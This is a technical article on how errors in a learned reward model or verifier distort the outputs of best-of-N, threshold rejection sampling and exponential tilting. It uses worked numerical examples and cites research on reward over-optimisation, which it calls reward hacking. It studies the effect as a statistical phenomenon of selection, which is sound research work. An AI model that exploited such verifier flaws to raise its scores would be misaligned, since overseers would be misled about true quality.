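# How errors in a learned reward model change the outputs of verifier-based sampling

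## What is verifier-based sampling, and where do errors in the score come from?

Verifier-based sampling is a way to get better outputs from a generative model without retraining it. The system draws several outputs for the same prompt, scores each with what is usually called a *verifier*, and uses the scores to decide which one to return. In a few domains an almost perfect verifier exists, such as a program that runs the unit tests for a piece of code or compares a final number with the known answer. Elsewhere the verifier is usually a second model that has learned from examples to predict quality, and it makes mistakes. Programs also miss some errors. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROC-n-reroll* that insecure code can pass static tests and that flawed reasoning can arrive at the right number.

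Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe the setting with three objects. The base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the generative model: given a prompt $x$, it produces the output $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The true reward, $r^*(x,y)$, is the quality that somebody actually wants, such as the correctness of a proof or the helpfulness of a reply. The estimated reward, $\hat r(x,y)$, is the score that the verifier gives. The estimation error is then the difference

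$$\delta(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y),$$

so a positive $\delta$ means that the verifier overrates the output. While sampling, the system has $\hat r$ but not $r^*$, and therefore cannot compute $\delta$ either.

For a sum with one right answer, $r^*$ is 1 or 0, but it is less clear that such a number exists for the quality of a story. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that if people only compare outputs in pairs, their choices may determine only the order of the outputs.

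### Three selection rules

*Threshold rejection sampling* draws and scores outputs one at a time, and returns the first whose score $\hat r$ is at least $\tau$, a threshold chosen in advance. The number of draws is random. If one output in fifty clears the threshold, the procedure takes fifty draws on average, and raising $\tau$ makes it slower. Dorner and colleagues see two practical drawbacks: the user controls the budget only indirectly, through $\tau$, and the draws are hard to run in parallel.

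*Best-of-N* instead draws a fixed number $N$ of outputs independently, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest $\hat r$, breaking ties at random. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change the selection.

*Exponential tilting* is softer than either. It aims to return each output with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)$, so that a high score makes an output more likely without making it certain. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, implement it by random acceptance. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest score available. Draw an output, compute

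$$a = \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

and accept the output with probability $a$; if it fails, draw again. With $\beta = 0.5$, an output that scores one point below the maximum has a 14% chance of acceptance. As $\beta$ grows, the rule accepts nearly everything and gives back the base model. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, only the top-scoring output survives. Liu and colleagues read $\beta$ as a statement of how far one trusts the reward model, and they advise a larger value when the model is shaky. A small $\beta$ also costs more: in the worst case the expected number of draws grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by $\beta$.

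The threshold rule and the tilting rule both draw a sample from the base model and accept it with probability proportional to a weight, a form given in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025). The weight for the threshold rule is 1 if the score $\hat r$ is above $\tau$ and 0 if it is below, and the weight for tilting is $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$.

All three rules change the probabilities with which outputs come back, and the usual measure of how much is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If the whole procedure returns $y$ with probability $p(y)$, then

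$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over returned outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made each output. It is zero if selection changes nothing. If a threshold lets through one output in a hundred, every survivor becomes a hundred times more probable, and the divergence is $\log 100$, about 4.6. The divergence also gives a reason to choose the exponential form. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of maximising the average reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and the exponential tilt is the exact solution.

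### Origins and present use

The method took its present form at OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked people to choose between summaries of Reddit posts and fitted a reward model to the choices. They used it mainly as a target for reinforcement learning, but also for best-of-N. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, drew 100 solutions to each grade-school problem and returned the one with the highest verifier score. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter generator without one. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. Two months later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, presented a version of GPT-3 that could search the web.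 Human judges preferred its best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time, and to answers by human demonstrators 56% of the time.

(A warning about names: Nakano and colleagues call best-of-N "rejection sampling", as many later papers do. Statisticians keep that term for procedures that accept or reject one draw at a time.)

The method has two main uses today, and the first is choosing answers at run time. Dorner and colleagues cite the "high compute" mode of Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of best-of-N in a commercial product. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) pairs a generator of mathematical proofs with a trained proof verifier. With a large run-time budget, the system reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a procedure adapted from DeepSeek's. A model writes a pool of solutions and grades each one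 several times, giving 0 for a major error, 0.5 for a minor one and 1 for a correct solution. The procedure averages the grades, refines the best solutions, and returns the one with the highest average.

The other use is filtering training data. Developers draw many outputs, keep those that score well, and train the next model on them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, ranks this among the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. For example, the developers of *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, drew four reasoning traces per query and kept a trace only if, among other tests, its final answer reached a reward threshold set for the task. That reward is a fairly safe filter because it compares the answer with a known one. When the filter is a learned model, the outputs it wrongly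 scores highly end up in the next model's training set.

### Fitting a reward model

The simpler of the two common ways to obtain $\hat r$ is to train it on correctness labels. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, labeled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the verifier to predict the probability that a solution is right.

For summaries or conversations no answer key exists, so developers collect comparisons: a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into a score, they need an assumption about how choices depend on quality. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

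$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two outputs of equal quality each win half the time. A gap of one point gives the better output a 73% chance of winning. Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y_{\text{win}}) - \hat r(x,y_{\text{lose}}))$ over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

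The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is a convention, and adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The size of $\delta$ is meaningful only once some such convention is set.

### Why the fitted score is wrong

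Under ideal conditions, the learned score would have no errors. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points to a large body of work showing that this kind of fitting recovers the true parameters if the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. This result assumes that the amount of data keeps growing and that the reward model can express the truth.

Reward models are trained on finite data, and their accuracy improves slowly as the data grows. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and each doubling raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1%. Nakano and colleagues had around 16,000 training comparisons and gained about 1.8% per doubling. Large differences in quality are especially hard to measure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the worse output wins about seven times in a thousand when the rewards differ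 by five points, and about once in a thousand when they differ by seven. Telling those two gaps apart takes many comparisons, and Sriraman and Block note that the number needed grows exponentially with the largest reward.

Labels are also noisy. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. More data can average out this sort of noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 simulated Bradley–Terry labels, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless label. The results still followed the predicted trend, with a slightly looser fit, and the authors suspect that the noise needs additional samples to average out. More labels do not remove errors that all lean in the same direction. For example, Cobbe and colleagues marked solutions by their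 final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct, and a verifier trained on such labels learns to accept some bad reasoning.

Errors caused by limited capacity are harder to identify. A reward model with too few parameters cannot represent everything that makes an output good, so it relies on cruder cues. Cobbe and colleagues suspected their verifiers did this, because a small verifier worked remarkably well with a large generator. Length is one such cue. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary. When the improvement also made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while their larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. This bias toward longer summaries could come from the training data as easily as from the model's size.

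The last source of error matters most for sampling, because selection makes it worse. Developers train the reward model on typical outputs, usually drawn from the base model or its relatives, and have reason to expect $\hat r \approx r^*$ only on such outputs, but selection favors untypical ones. With 100 training solutions per problem, a kind of output that appears once in 10,000 draws will be missing from the training data for nearly every problem, so the verifier has to extrapolate to score it. Best-of-10,000 will more likely than not have such an output among its candidates. If its score is too low, little changes because another candidate wins, but if its score is too high, the procedure returns the unusual output. Among candidates of equal true quality, best-of-N always returns the one with the largest $\delta$.

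### Average error and selected error

This happens in the *upper tail* of the distribution, the small share of outputs, say the top 1%, with the highest estimated rewards. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures of best-of-N to reward-model errors in the tail. When such errors are bad enough, they cause *reward over-optimisation*, in which stronger selection (a larger $N$, a higher $\tau$, a smaller $\beta$) keeps raising the estimated reward of the returned output while its true reward falls. Many papers call this reward hacking. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses that term more specifically, for cases where best-of-N accuracy first improves with $N$, then decays because the top scores among incorrect answers overtake the top scores among correct ones.

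The usual measures of a reward model's quality are averages, so they can hide rare errors that best-of-N sampling is likely to select. Accuracy on held-out pairs is one such average, and the mean squared error $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta(x,y)^2]$ that Huang and colleagues use in their theory is another. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the verifier scores 99% of the base model's outputs exactly right. The other 1% have a true reward of 0, but the verifier gives them a 1, which is higher than it gives any other output. The mean squared error is only 0.01. A single draw from the base model returns a worthless output 1% of the time. Best-of-64 returns one whenever the 64 candidates include at least one, which happens 47% of the time, and with 500 candidates it is nearly certain.

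Conversely, if a verifier randomly shuffled the scores within the bottom half of all outputs, its average error would be much larger, but best-of-64 would still return the same answers almost every time.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for best-of-N in general. At $N = 64$, the selected output is above the 99th percentile of the score about half the time, so a defect confined to outputs in that range can determine how the system performs while barely changing any average. A small average error in $\hat r$ therefore does not imply a small error in the selected output. How much true reward can be lost when a verifier has a given average error, and how does the loss depend on the strength of selection?

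## How does an error in the score change which outputs are returned?

How much damage an error in the score does depends on the selection rule. Under thresholding, an error matters only if it moves an output across the threshold, and under best-of-N, only if it changes the order of the outputs. Under tilting, the exact size of the error matters. To find how much damage an average error can do, we therefore have to start from each rule's output distribution. Each derivation is for a single prompt, so we omit $x$ from the notation.

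Every rule multiplies the base model's probability of an output by some weight $w(y) = p(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The weights average to 1 under the base model, because the new probabilities must sum to one. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r^*, w).$$

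*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) gives this identity for tilting, but the argument works for any rule that only returns outputs the base model can produce. The verifier's errors affect the true reward only by changing the weights $w$. Selection raises the true reward if the weights are larger on better outputs, and lowers it if they are larger on worse ones.

### An example with one overrated kind of output

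Suppose that a base model produces four kinds of output, and that the verifier scores three of them exactly right.

| Kind | Base probability | True reward $r^*$ | Estimated reward $\hat r$ | Error $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mediocre | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Poor | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misjudged | 0.01 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A single draw has an average true reward of $0.10 \times 1 + 0.60 \times 0.5 = 0.400$. The verifier's mean squared error is $0.01 \times 1.5^2 = 0.0225$. Given two random outputs of unequal quality, it scores the better one higher 97% of the time, which would be high accuracy for a real reward model. It errs only on one kind of output, which makes up 1% of draws, has a true reward of 0, and gets the highest score.

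### Thresholding

Let $a$ be the probability that a single draw scores at least $\tau$. Threshold rejection sampling returns $y$ on draw $k$ if the first $k-1$ draws fail and draw $k$ is $y$. For an output that clears the threshold, this has probability $(1-a)^{k-1}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Summing over all $k$ gives

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{a} \quad \text{if } \hat r(y) \ge \tau, \qquad p_\tau(y) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

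The returned outputs follow the base model's distribution conditioned on $\hat r \ge \tau$, where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\tau$ is the acceptance threshold. With an exact score, the condition would be $r^* \ge \tau$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. An error therefore changes the decision about an output only if $\tau$ lies between its true and estimated rewards. Once an output's estimated reward reaches $\tau$, the size of any overestimate makes no difference.

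In the example, a threshold of 1 accepts the good and the misjudged outputs, which together make up 11% of all draws. Ten in eleven of the accepted outputs are good, so the average true reward is 0.909, and the procedure needs about nine draws on average. A threshold of 1.2 accepts only misjudged outputs, so the average true reward falls to 0 and the procedure needs 100 draws on average. The average estimated reward rises from 1.05 to 1.5, so the stricter threshold would look like an improvement to someone who saw only the scores.

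Thresholding at 1 does well because it makes every output it accepts more probable by the same factor, about nine. A kind of output that makes up one in eleven acceptable draws therefore also makes up one in eleven returned outputs. The other two rules favor the misjudged outputs over the good ones.

### Exponential tilting

With an exact score, tilting would return outputs from the *intended* distribution $p^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r^*(y)/\beta)$. With the learned score it returns them from the *realised* distribution $\hat p(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)$. Since $\hat r = r^* + \delta$, the realised weight is the intended weight times $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. Dividing by whatever makes the probabilities sum to one gives the density-distortion formula:

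$$\frac{\hat p(y)}{p^*(y)} = \frac{\exp(\delta(y)/\beta)}{\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\!\left[\exp(\delta/\beta)\right]}.$$

If $\delta$ is the same for every output, the ratio is 1, so a verifier that overrates every output by three points selects exactly as a perfect verifier would. Only differences in error between outputs change the selection, and their effect on the odds is exponential in $1/\beta$. If the verifier overrates one output by half a point relative to another, the error multiplies the odds of selecting the first over the second by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.25$ and by 148 at $\beta = 0.1$.

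Suppose that no error is larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The numerator then lies between $e^{-\varepsilon/\beta}$ and $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, and so does the denominator, because it is an average of such terms. The ratio can therefore be at most $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$ and at least $e^{-2\varepsilon/\beta}$. The KL divergence between the two distributions is an average of log ratios, so it is at most $2\varepsilon/\beta$. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove this bound for control policies, where the score is a learned estimate of how much an action will pay off in the long run. They conclude that no fixed selection strength can both exploit a reliable score and protect against an unreliable one. On a simulated robot task, two training methods with a fixed strength fell from over 80% success to near zero. (Those methods also follow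 the gradient of the score during training, so the collapse isn't a clean test of the formula.)

The example shows what the formula does to actual probabilities at $\beta = 0.25$:

| Kind | Base model | Intended | Realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10.0% | 53.6% | 38.4% |
| Mediocre | 60.0% | 43.5% | 31.2% |
| Poor | 29.0% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Misjudged | 1.0% | 0.1% | 28.4% |
| **Average true reward** | 0.400 | 0.753 | 0.540 |

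The numerator for misjudged outputs is $e^{6} \approx 403$ and the denominator is 1.39, so the error makes misjudged outputs 289 times more probable than intended. Every other output loses 28% of its probability, although the verifier scores it correctly. The general bound allows a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, which is far too pessimistic here. Because a constant error cancels, we can replace $2\varepsilon$ with the difference between the largest and smallest errors, which lowers the bound to 403.

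Stronger tilting makes matters worse. The true reward peaks at 0.570 near $\beta = 0.33$ and is down to 0.064 at $\beta = 0.1$.

#### Which average of the error matters

Since constant errors cancel, one might expect the distortion to depend on the variance of $\delta$. It does, but not on the variance under the base model. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, who work on steering image and molecule generators, move from the true to the estimated reward in small steps. Let $p_s(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big((r^*(y) + s\,\delta(y))/\beta\big)$, so that $s = 0$ is the intended distribution and $s = 1$ the realised one. Then

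$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p^*) = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\int_0^1 s\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_s}[\delta]\,ds.$$

If the true and estimated rewards are jointly Gaussian under the base model, the variance is constant along the path and the divergence is $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\delta]/(2\beta^2)$. If the score also explains 80% of the variance in the true reward, the KL divergence between the realised and intended distributions is a fifth of that between the base model and the intended distribution. Karczewski and colleagues' linear predictors of six molecular properties explained between 59% and 80% of the variance.

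The example is far from Gaussian. The variance of $\delta$ under the base model is 0.022, so the Gaussian formula predicts a divergence of 0.18, but the actual divergence is 1.37. Along the path the variance rises from 0.002 to 0.457, because tilting moves probability onto the outputs where the error is. We can therefore learn little about strong tilting by measuring the error on ordinary outputs. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) makes a similar point with a tilted average of the squared error, which increases as selection gets stronger and in the limit equals the largest squared error of any output.

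A changed distribution need not be a worse one. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) follows the average true reward along the same kind of path and finds that its slope is a covariance between the true reward and the error. In the present notation,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r^*] = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 \mathrm{Cov}_{p_s}(r^*, \delta)\,ds.$$

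The error does harm when it tends to be higher for outputs with low true reward. This happens in the example, where the integral gives a loss of 0.213. If the error is statistically independent of the true reward under the base model, and the average of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ is finite, the covariance is zero all along the path, so tilting with the noisy score returns good and bad outputs in exactly the intended proportions.

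The noise spreads the scores out, so an exact sampler must discard more draws to produce each output. Best-of-N can't compensate by drawing more because its number of draws is fixed.

#### The cost of sampling from the tilt

For the example at $\beta = 0.25$, the accept-or-reject procedure of Liu and colleagues needs 28.4 draws on average. A common approximation, *soft best-of-N*, instead draws a fixed number $N$ of candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. For non-negative bounded scores, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method's average estimated reward falls short of the exact tilt's by a fraction of at most $M/(M+N)$. The constant $M$ is one less than the expected number of draws for exact rejection sampling, so it is 27.4 here, and about 250 candidates guarantee a shortfall below 10%. This guarantee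 is of closeness to the *realised* distribution, so in the example a better approximation reproduces the distorted probabilities more faithfully.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N returns an output that scores at most $s$ exactly when all $N$ candidates score at most $s$. If $F(y)$ is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower, then

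$$p_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N,$$

a formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove for finitely many outputs with distinct scores. It applies equally to the four kinds of output in the example. Best-of-N returns a good output if all candidates score at most 1 but not all score at most 0.5, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.89^N$. It returns a mediocre output with probability $0.89^N - 0.29^N$. The average true reward is therefore

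$$V(N) = (0.99^N - 0.89^N) + 0.5\,(0.89^N - 0.29^N).$$

| $N$ | Share of misjudged outputs returned | Average estimated reward | Average true reward $V(N)$ | True reward if the score were exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.415 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.702 | 0.643 | 0.668 |
| 17 | 15.7% | 1.010 | 0.774 | 0.917 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 1.237 | 0.525 | 0.999 |
| 92 | 60.3% | 1.302 | 0.397 | 1.000 |
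| 256 | 92.4% | 1.462 | 0.076 | 1.000 |

With $N = 4$ candidates, the defect lowers the true reward by almost nothing. The true reward peaks at $N = 17$, while the estimated reward keeps rising with $N$. From $N = 92$ onwards, returning the first draw without a verifier would give a higher true reward.

#### Weights by rank

Language models rarely produce the same long text twice, so it is usually reasonable to treat the scores as continuous. Give each output its *score quantile* $u$, the share of the base model's outputs that score lower. The best output has $u$ close to 1 and the median output has $u = 0.5$. A candidate at quantile $u$ wins if the other $N - 1$ candidates all fall below it, which happens with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ candidates could be the one at $u$, so best-of-N multiplies the base probability of an output by

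$$w(u) = N u^{N-1}.$$

An output with the highest score becomes $N$ times more probable. Only outputs in the top 16% by score become more probable when $N = 17$, and only those in the top 6.4% when $N = 64$.

The size of the score does not appear in the formula because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If the verifier in the example gave misjudged outputs a 2 instead of a 1.5, nothing would change under best-of-N or under thresholding at 1, but the true reward under tilting with $\beta = 0.25$ would drop from 0.540 to 0.192. For the same reason, a misjudged output that scores 1.01 lowers the true reward under best-of-N as much as one that scores 100.

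The weights also give the KL divergence from the base model. Averaging $\log(N u^{N-1})$ over the returned outputs gives $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which many papers on best-of-N use to measure the strength of selection. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper bound when the same output can be sampled more than once. In the example, the formula gives 5.9 at $N = 1000$, but the divergence cannot exceed $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, its value when every returned output is misjudged.

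### The quantile identity

Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of the outputs at score quantile $u$. With a perfect verifier $Q$ would never fall as $u$ increases. With a fallible one, $Q$ records how good the outputs at each rank really are. The average true reward of best-of-N depends on the verifier only through this curve:

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

To prove this, let $r^*_i$ and $u_i$ be the true reward and quantile of candidate $i$. The winner's true reward is the sum of $r^*_i$ over all $i$, counting a term only if candidate $i$ wins. All candidates have the same distribution, so each term has the same average, and $V(N)$ is $N$ times the average of the first term. Given candidate 1's reward and quantile, the other quantiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so candidate 1 wins with probability $u_1^{N-1}$. This gives $V(N) = N\,\mathbb{E}[r^*_1 u_1^{N-1}]$.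 Replacing $r^*_1$ by its average at each quantile gives the integral.

Gui and colleagues credit the set-up to Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, and apply it much more widely. It still works when scores are tied, because $Q$ is constant across each tied block if best-of-N breaks ties at random. In the example, $Q$ is 0 up to $u = 0.29$, 0.5 from there to 0.89, 1 from there to 0.99, and 0 from 0.99 to 1. Substituting these values into the integral gives the formula for $V(N)$ above. The set-up also covers thresholding, since a threshold at quantile $t$ gives the unweighted average of $Q$ between $t$ and 1.

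The identity also saves work in experiments. Somebody who has a pool of $K$ outputs with scores and true rewards need not rerun best-of-N for each budget. If $r_{(j)}$ is the true reward of the output with the $j$-th lowest score, then

$$\hat V(N) = \sum_{j=N}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{K}{N}}\, r_{(j)}$$

is an unbiased estimate of $V(N)$ for every $N$ up to $K$. The fraction is the probability that the output of rank $j$ is the best of $N$ draws from the pool without replacement.

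### What one more sample adds

Suppose that $N$ candidates are in and the system draws another. The newcomer changes the result only if it scores higher than the current leader. In that case the true reward changes by however much $Q$ rises or falls between the leader's quantile and the newcomer's. For any level $u$ in between, the leader must be below $u$, which has probability $u^N$, and the newcomer above it, which has probability $1-u$. Adding up the changes in $Q$, each weighted by the chance that the newcomer jumps across it, gives

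$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so the gain from the 11th sample depends mostly on the slope of $Q$ around the 91st percentile, and the gain from the 101st on the slope around the 99th. As $N$ grows without limit, $V(N)$ approaches the value of $Q$ at $u = 1$, and the verifier's accuracy at lower percentiles eventually stops affecting the result.

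In the example, $Q$ jumps up by 0.5 at $u = 0.29$ and again at $u = 0.89$, then drops by 1 at $u = 0.99$. The gain from one more sample is

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = 0.355 \cdot 0.29^N + 0.055 \cdot 0.89^N - 0.01 \cdot 0.99^N.$$

The second draw adds 0.142. By $N = 10$ the first term is negligible, and the effect of another sample depends on the chance that it replaces a mediocre top-scoring output with a better one and the chance that it replaces a good one with a worse output whose score is too high. These two effects nearly cancel at $N = 16$, where another sample adds less than 0.00001, and the eighteenth sample is the first to make the result worse.

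### How often can the curve turn?

Gui and colleagues prove that, as $N$ increases, the true reward $V(N)$ switches between rising and falling no more often than $Q$ does. If $Q$ never decreases, neither does $V$. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V$ has at most one peak.

The single-peak case shows why. Let $Q$ rise up to the quantile $u_0$ and fall after it, and divide the gain from one more sample by $u_0^N$, which doesn't affect its sign. The rising and falling parts of $Q$ are then both weighted by $(u/u_0)^N(1-u)$, which shrinks as $N$ grows for $u$ below $u_0$, where $Q$ rises, and grows for $u$ above $u_0$, where $Q$ falls. The falling part therefore counts for relatively more as $N$ grows, so once another sample fails to help, no later sample will help either. The general proof extends Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has no more positive roots than its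 coefficients have sign changes. In the formula for the example, the three terms have signs plus, plus, minus, so there is one sign change and $V$ can turn only once.

Khalaf and colleagues made a stronger claim about best-of-N and a family of related rules, that for any bounded true reward the curve is either monotone or has exactly one turn. A small change to the example shows that this is false in general. Suppose one output in a million is excellent, with a true reward of 1 and an estimated reward of 2, and the probability of the misjudged kind is reduced by the same amount. The true reward still climbs to 0.774 at $N = 17$, then falls to 0.001 at $N = 1000$. By $N = 10{,}000{,}000$, the excellent output is nearly always among the candidates, and the true reward is back above 0.999. Both $Q$ and $V$ turn twice in this example.

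Their conclusion does hold if $Q$ switches between rising and falling at most once. The curve then has one of the four shapes they list: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise.

$V$ can also have fewer turns than $Q$. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, computes an example with five outputs and two faulty scores. One score overrates two rare, low-quality outputs. Under this score, the true reward of best-of-N rises from 0.309 to 0.680, then declines towards 0.100, and tilting follows a similar path. The other score gives the top rank to a worthless output that the base model produces half the time. $Q$ still rises through the lower half of the ranking before it drops to zero, but $V$ never rises. Going from one candidate to two cuts the true reward from 0.309 to 0.179, because two draws usually include the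 worthless output. Whether increasing $N$ helps at first therefore depends on how common the overrated outputs are.

The identity still holds if one averages $Q$ over prompts first, but averaging can add turns to the curve. If $Q$ peaks early for easy prompts and late for hard ones, the averaged curve may have two peaks even though each prompt's curve has only one.

### Defects that stay invisible

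Suppose that two verifiers have the same $Q$ everywhere except in the top share $d$ of the scores. Best-of-N can give different average results under the two only when the winner comes from that top share, which happens with probability $1 - (1-d)^N$. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two values of $V(N)$ therefore differ by at most

$$1 - (1-d)^N \le N d.$$

The defect has almost no effect while $N$ is much smaller than $1/d$. It begins to affect the result around $N = 1/d$, and determines it when $N$ is much larger. Gui and colleagues call this the invisible-tail lemma.

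The bound is tight when the verifier in the example is compared with one whose top 1% of outputs really do have a true reward of 1. The gap between the two is exactly $1 - 0.99^N$, which is about 0.04 at $N = 4$, 0.63 at $N = 100$, and 0.92 at $N = 256$. A developer who tested both verifiers with four candidates per prompt would need a large experiment to tell them apart.

Even a carefully measured best-of-N curve therefore cannot rule out a decline beyond the largest $N$ tested. Suppose the misjudged outputs were a hundred times rarer, at one in 10,000, and poor outputs replaced the rest. The mean squared error would fall a hundredfold, to 0.000225. Best-of-N would reach a true reward of 0.993 at $N = 59$, so a test that stopped at $N = 64$ would make the system look almost perfect. The true reward would still drop below the base model's, at around $N = 9200$ instead of 92, and would still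 approach zero as $N$ grew.

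## When outputs are simply right or wrong, how far do false acceptances limit accuracy?

A final answer to a sum is right or wrong, and a program either meets its specification or doesn't. When the true reward takes only the values 1 and 0, its average is the accuracy: the share of returned outputs that are correct. A verifier that accepts or rejects outputs can then make only two mistakes, rejecting a correct output or accepting an incorrect one, and for a given prompt three numbers determine the result. The base accuracy $\pi$ (without a subscript) is the share of the base model's outputs that are correct. The true acceptance rate $T$ is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false acceptance rate $F$ is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. (In this section $F$ no longer stands for a cumulative probability.)

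### What one fixed check can achieve

A single draw is correct and passes the check with probability $T\pi$, and is incorrect but passes anyway with probability $F(1-\pi)$. Threshold rejection sampling returns the first draw that passes, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}, \qquad \text{expected draws} = \frac{1}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}.$$

If $\pi = 0.3$, $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.05$, then 300 of 1000 draws are correct, and the verifier accepts 270 of them. It also accepts 35 of the 700 incorrect ones. The accuracy is therefore $270/305 = 0.885$, and the procedure takes 3.3 draws on average.

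The check multiplies the odds of a correct output by $T/F$, which is 18 here. A verifier that accepted half as many correct outputs and half as many incorrect ones would give the same accuracy but take twice as long. If $F$ were zero, every returned output would be correct, even if the verifier rejected most of the correct ones.

More sampling can't remove the remaining 11.5% of errors, because the draws for a prompt are independent and the check is the same each time. An output that passes on the fiftieth draw is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first. Rerunning the same unit tests on the chosen program doesn't help either, since the results will be the same.

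Real systems give up after some number of draws $N$. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts giving up as a failure and shows that the success rate is

$$\text{accuracy} \times \big(1 - (1-s)^N\big), \qquad s = T\pi + F(1-\pi).$$

Only the second factor, the probability that anything passes, depends on $N$. In the example, the success rate is 27% with one draw, 59% with three and 86% with ten, and it never exceeds 88.5%. The one-draw rate is lower than the 30% without a verifier because a rejected correct output has no replacement. Iyengar found this effect in data from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, where filtering a single attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

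The ceiling also depends heavily on how hard the prompt is. With the same verifier:

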